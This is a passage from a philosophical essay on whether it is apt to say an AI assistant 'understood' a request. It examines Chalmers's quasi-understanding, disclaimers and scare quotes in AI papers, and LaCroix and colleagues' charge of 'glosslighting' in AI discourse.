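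It is less clear that this approach avoids commitment. Suppose Shanahan tells the user that "understood" is entirely appropriate here, with no caveats, and she says, "So it did understand me." He can hardly decline to agree, since anyone who says a sentence is appropriate to assert without caveats should be willing to assert it. He can still refuse a further question about whether the assistant understood in some deeper sense that the use of the word doesn't address, and that may be all he wants. But the facts that make the word appropriate, such as the system's ability to find things out and change what it does accordingly, look very like the conditions of an undemanding literal reading. A philosopher who thinks that understanding requires experience will say that whether the word is appropriate depends on experience too.

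Leighton makes a related proposal in *Do LLMs Speak?* about whether language models take part in language. Proponents of rival theories of meaning agree that people use the output of models to coordinate what they do, draw inferences from it and get it corrected, but disagree about what else is necessary, such as communicative intentions. Leighton would add such requirements only when a particular purpose calls for them. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well enough without the elaborate intentions that the philosopher Paul Grice required of speakers, though we may need those intentions to explain hints and lies.

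We could treat "understand" in the same way and ask what the user wants the word for. A reliable ability is enough if she wants to know whether to check her calendar, but not if she wants somebody to blame when Dana misses the meeting. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, for example by correcting a mistake when someone points it out, from treating one's claims as commitments one must answer for. The assistant may have understood well enough to correct the time, even if nobody can hold it responsible.

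This method is useful, but Leighton's use of it isn't neutral about minds. Leighton states near the start of the paper that a model "forms no beliefs, entertains no intentions, and possesses no awareness". A writer could leave out that claim and still follow the rest of the method.

### Quasi-understanding

Putnam's paper contains another way to stay neutral, which is to put the word in quotation marks. He wrote that the robot Oscar "knows" things, and explained that this "knowing" plays the same part in Oscar's behaviour as knowing plays in ours, whether or not it is real knowing. He called the marks "raised-eyebrow quotes".

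Chalmers proposes a more cautious term, *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as having the belief, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation (*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief itself. Chalmers points out that most philosophers don't accept that account of belief, and he uses the condition only to define his new term, an approach he calls *quasi-interpretivism*.

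Similarly, a system *quasi-understands* a request if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that understood it. This term keeps most of the ordinary word's structure. An assistant that writes to Dana Webb because it took her for the person in the meeting has quasi-misunderstood whom the user meant. The user's claim can also be false, since we might find from the log or a few more requests that the interpretation doesn't fit. But Searle, Strawson, and Cappelen and Dever could all accept the claim without giving up anything they believe, which is what the user wanted.

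In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers who look inside AI systems to be able to log what a system takes to be true and what it is aiming at. For those who would like to stay out of the debate over whether only things with minds can have beliefs, he recommends using "generalized propositional attitudes", a broader class he defines that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

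Hearers can easily mistake "quasi" for a denial. A speaker may say that a model "quasi-understood" a request in order to leave open whether it really understood, but the more natural way to hear this is "It didn't understand, it only quasi-understood", since a quasi-official visit isn't an official one. On Chalmers's definition, something can both quasi-understand and understand. The secretary did both, because his behaviour is also interpretable in the right way. A hearer who thinks that sounds wrong is probably using the everyday sense of the prefix. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, the announcement of a talk by Chalmers, describes chatbots as "at least quasi-agents", where "at least" prevents the misreading. In an abstract for the talk at another institution, Chalmers writes that they "can be understood as quasi-agents", which a reader could easily take as a polite way of saying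 that they aren't agents.

The definition may also assume more about minds than it seems to. Saying that the assistant *checked* the calendar and *told* Dana already suggests that somebody did these things. We can easily avoid that by describing the same behaviour as text and changes to a database. The word "interpretable" is harder to deal with. As the example of Wittgenstein's pupil showed, any stretch of behaviour fits more than one interpretation, and with a sufficiently odd scheme we could interpret a stone as having understood "Stay where you are". Whether the definition takes a stand on minds therefore depends largely on what makes a scheme appropriate. If an appropriate scheme is one that gives simple and accurate predictions, it need not assume anything about minds. But if we choose the scheme because it gives sensible results for people and dogs and none for stones, then our opinions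 about what has a mind have helped decide what counts as understanding.

Congdon complains that the term covers far too much. Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. Congdon adds that by this standard ELIZA had a quasi-desire to know more about the people who typed to it, although ELIZA seems to differ from a modern language model in kind, not just in degree. He thinks much of Chalmers's argument would stay the same if ELIZA replaced GPT-5.

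But a term that applies so easily can still be informative if we say what a system quasi-understands. The vacuum cleaner may quasi-understand an instruction to clean the hall, but it doesn't quasi-understand the request about Dana. Neither did ELIZA, which would at best have asked the user how she felt about Dana. The assistant does quasi-understand that request, which is what the user wanted to know about, so the term distinguishes it from the other two. Congdon is right that the term can't show whether the assistant differs from them in some deeper way.

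His other main objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs depend too much on context to count as a psychological state, since they reverse as soon as we tell the model to play a villain. Chalmers concedes something like this about belief. He suggests that a model has no stable belief where its answers vary with the prompt, and he compares it to a person who neither quite believes something nor quite disbelieves it. But if the model plays a convincing villain as soon as we ask, that is good evidence that it quasi-understood the request.

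Congdon also thinks that philosophers will eventually have to find out whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Chalmers doesn't deny this. He leaves the question of whether AI systems have genuine mental states to a separate project, and expects some of the dispute to be verbal because people use "belief" for several different notions. Adding "quasi-" therefore postpones the question. Someone arranging meetings can wait for an answer, but "It quasi-understood you" doesn't tell a person who confided in a chatbot after a bereavement what they want to know, which is whether anyone understood.

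### Disclaimers and scare quotes

Most people who want to avoid commitment use the ordinary word rather than inventing a term, and add that they don't mean much by it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give several examples from papers about language models. In a footnote, Li Ji-An and colleagues explain that they use words such as "thought" and "metacognition" for what models do, without implying that models are conscious or equivalent to humans. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead defines his term, saying that a model has "introspective awareness" if it can describe some aspect of its internal state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses "belief" only to predict what models do, and leaves open whether a belief has to be a particular kind of internal state.

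A disclaimer can cancel what a word suggests, but not what it entails. "The model understood the question, but we don't claim that it is conscious" is consistent on most readings, and the disclaimer may stop some readers from drawing the wrong conclusion. But "The model understood the question, but we don't claim that it got the question right" withdraws its own first claim, because understanding a question entails getting it right. A researcher who doesn't want even that commitment has to give the word a new meaning.

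On a demanding reading, understanding entails experience, so the disclaimer about consciousness won't help there either. The researcher can decline to take a view on experience, as someone in 1700 could have declined to discuss what water is made of. But if understanding requires experience and the model has none, her claim that the model understands is still false.

Scare quotes are even less reliable, because they don't show which part of the meaning to drop. "The model 'understood' the question" could mean that it understood in a stretched sense, that other people would put it that way, or that it didn't understand at all. Writers also find it hard to use scare quotes consistently. In a sentence that LaCroix and colleagues quote, Ji-An and colleagues put "introspect" in quotation marks and then explain it as acquiring knowledge of internal states, with no marks around "knowledge". Jason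 Wei and colleagues at Google wrote in 2022 that they were leaving open whether a network that writes out intermediate steps is actually "reasoning", but in their paper's title they wrote that this method "Elicits Reasoning", with no quotation marks around "Reasoning".

The habit of attaching disclaimers to strong claims is older than language models. In *Machines with a Point of View*, a review of a book by Margaret Boden on computational psychology, Putnam (1982) noticed that she made what seemed to be strong claims and put judicious disclaimers before or after them. He was tempted to say that she had a "disclaimer mode".

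### Having it both ways

LaCroix and colleagues think this pattern does harm. A word with several related meanings is *polysemous*, which is usually harmless. The polysemy becomes *strategic* when the different meanings reach different audiences, or when the speaker can deny one of them if challenged. They compare this to insinuation. When George W. Bush gave the *Dred Scott* case, in which the Supreme Court upheld slavery, as an example of a wrong decision, he hinted that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, though nothing he officially said committed him to that.

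The term *glosslighting*, coined from "glossary" and "gaslight", means using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to fall back on the technical one. "Hallucination" makes people think of a mind that sees things, but a specialist can say it only means made-up output. "Alignment" evokes harmony with human values, though in practice it may mean a score on a narrow substitute for them. In 2025 Google described AI agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory", whereas a technical definition of an agent may require little more than a loop that generates text and calls tools. A use counts as glosslighting if its effect is foreseeable and is rewarded with funding, publicity and sales, even if nobody intends to mislead.

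They mention "understand" among the verbs that invite audiences to infer more than a system does. It fits their definition a little less well than "hallucination" because it has no agreed technical meaning to fall back on, but a speaker can supply one when she needs it. Suppose a company advertises an assistant that "understands your business", and when a customer complains, a spokesperson says the phrase refers to the assistant's score on a reading comprehension test. We can check this explanation by substituting it into the advertisement. "Our assistant scores 91 on a reading comprehension test" wouldn't have sold the product, so the advertisement relied on the everyday meaning of "understands".

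The charge seems right about cases like this, but LaCroix and colleagues extend it further than their argument supports. Glosslighting misleads only if what the familiar word conveys is false. They argue that "hallucination" is a bad word for a model's errors because a model has no perceptions, which is a claim about the model. To reject "understood", they would need a separate claim about the model. If the assistant did work out what the user wanted, then someone who says that it understood her, and conveys only that, has misled nobody. So a critic who objects to the word in every case is also taking a stand on what models can do.

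Unintentional glosslighting is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary scientific practice of redefining everyday words. Physicists redefined "work" so that a man holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and nobody suspects them of manipulation. LaCroix and colleagues could reply that an AI company may well gain when people misunderstand "understands", whereas a physics department gains nothing when they misunderstand "work". That is plausible, but how much the company gains depends on what people actually infer, and the experiments so far found that mental wording alone had little effect on trust.

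Ambiguity can also work in the other direction. A company whose assistant has sent confidential figures to the wrong person may find it convenient to say that the system "only predicts text". This is true in the technical sense, but it also suggests that nobody could have expected better.

### What it costs to avoid the word

The obvious way to avoid taking a stand on minds is to stop using mental words for machines. Like McCarthy, Chalmers accepts that this is possible in principle, and he adds that predictions based on a system's algorithm will often be better. But he thinks they would leave out the system's reasons.

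He gives an example from safety research. Suppose researchers find that a system's internal patterns for "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the patterns alone don't show which. Even if researchers can recover a complete sentence, such as "people in this group often fail to get loans", the system may be recording a fact or pursuing a goal. Researchers need some way to mark these differences, and people already use the concepts of belief and desire to do so.

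The user with the calendar has a smaller version of the same problem. If she reports that the assistant "put the wrong address in the message", an engineer doesn't know where to look. He can start with how the assistant found out who was in the meeting if she says instead that it "misunderstood which Dana I meant".

Chalmers suggests that "model", "goal" and "probability" are less loaded than "belief", "desire" and "credence". They probably are, but LaCroix and colleagues include goals and goal-directed behaviour in their list of terms that work like "hallucination". They also discuss Luccioni's recommendation, made with Anna Rogers, that scientific papers avoid even the term "language model" and name the underlying architecture instead. Congdon prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer", but steering presumably means trying to get somewhere. Anyone who wants words with no human associations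 will have to keep replacing them, and will end up with a label like McDermott's G0034, which tells the reader nothing.

It seems better to keep the word and replace the general disclaimer with a specific one. Readers who see "We use 'understood' without implying human-like understanding" have to guess what the word does mean. They would know which claim the authors would defend if the disclaimer were "By 'understood' we mean that the model carried out the request correctly in twenty different wordings; we didn't test whether it could explain the request, and nothing here bears on whether it has experiences." The authors would also have much less room to retreat, because they would have stated the narrow meaning before anyone challenged them. They should use the word in the same sense in the title. A journalist may still drop the explanation and write that the model understands people, and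 LaCroix and colleagues would say that the authors could have foreseen this.
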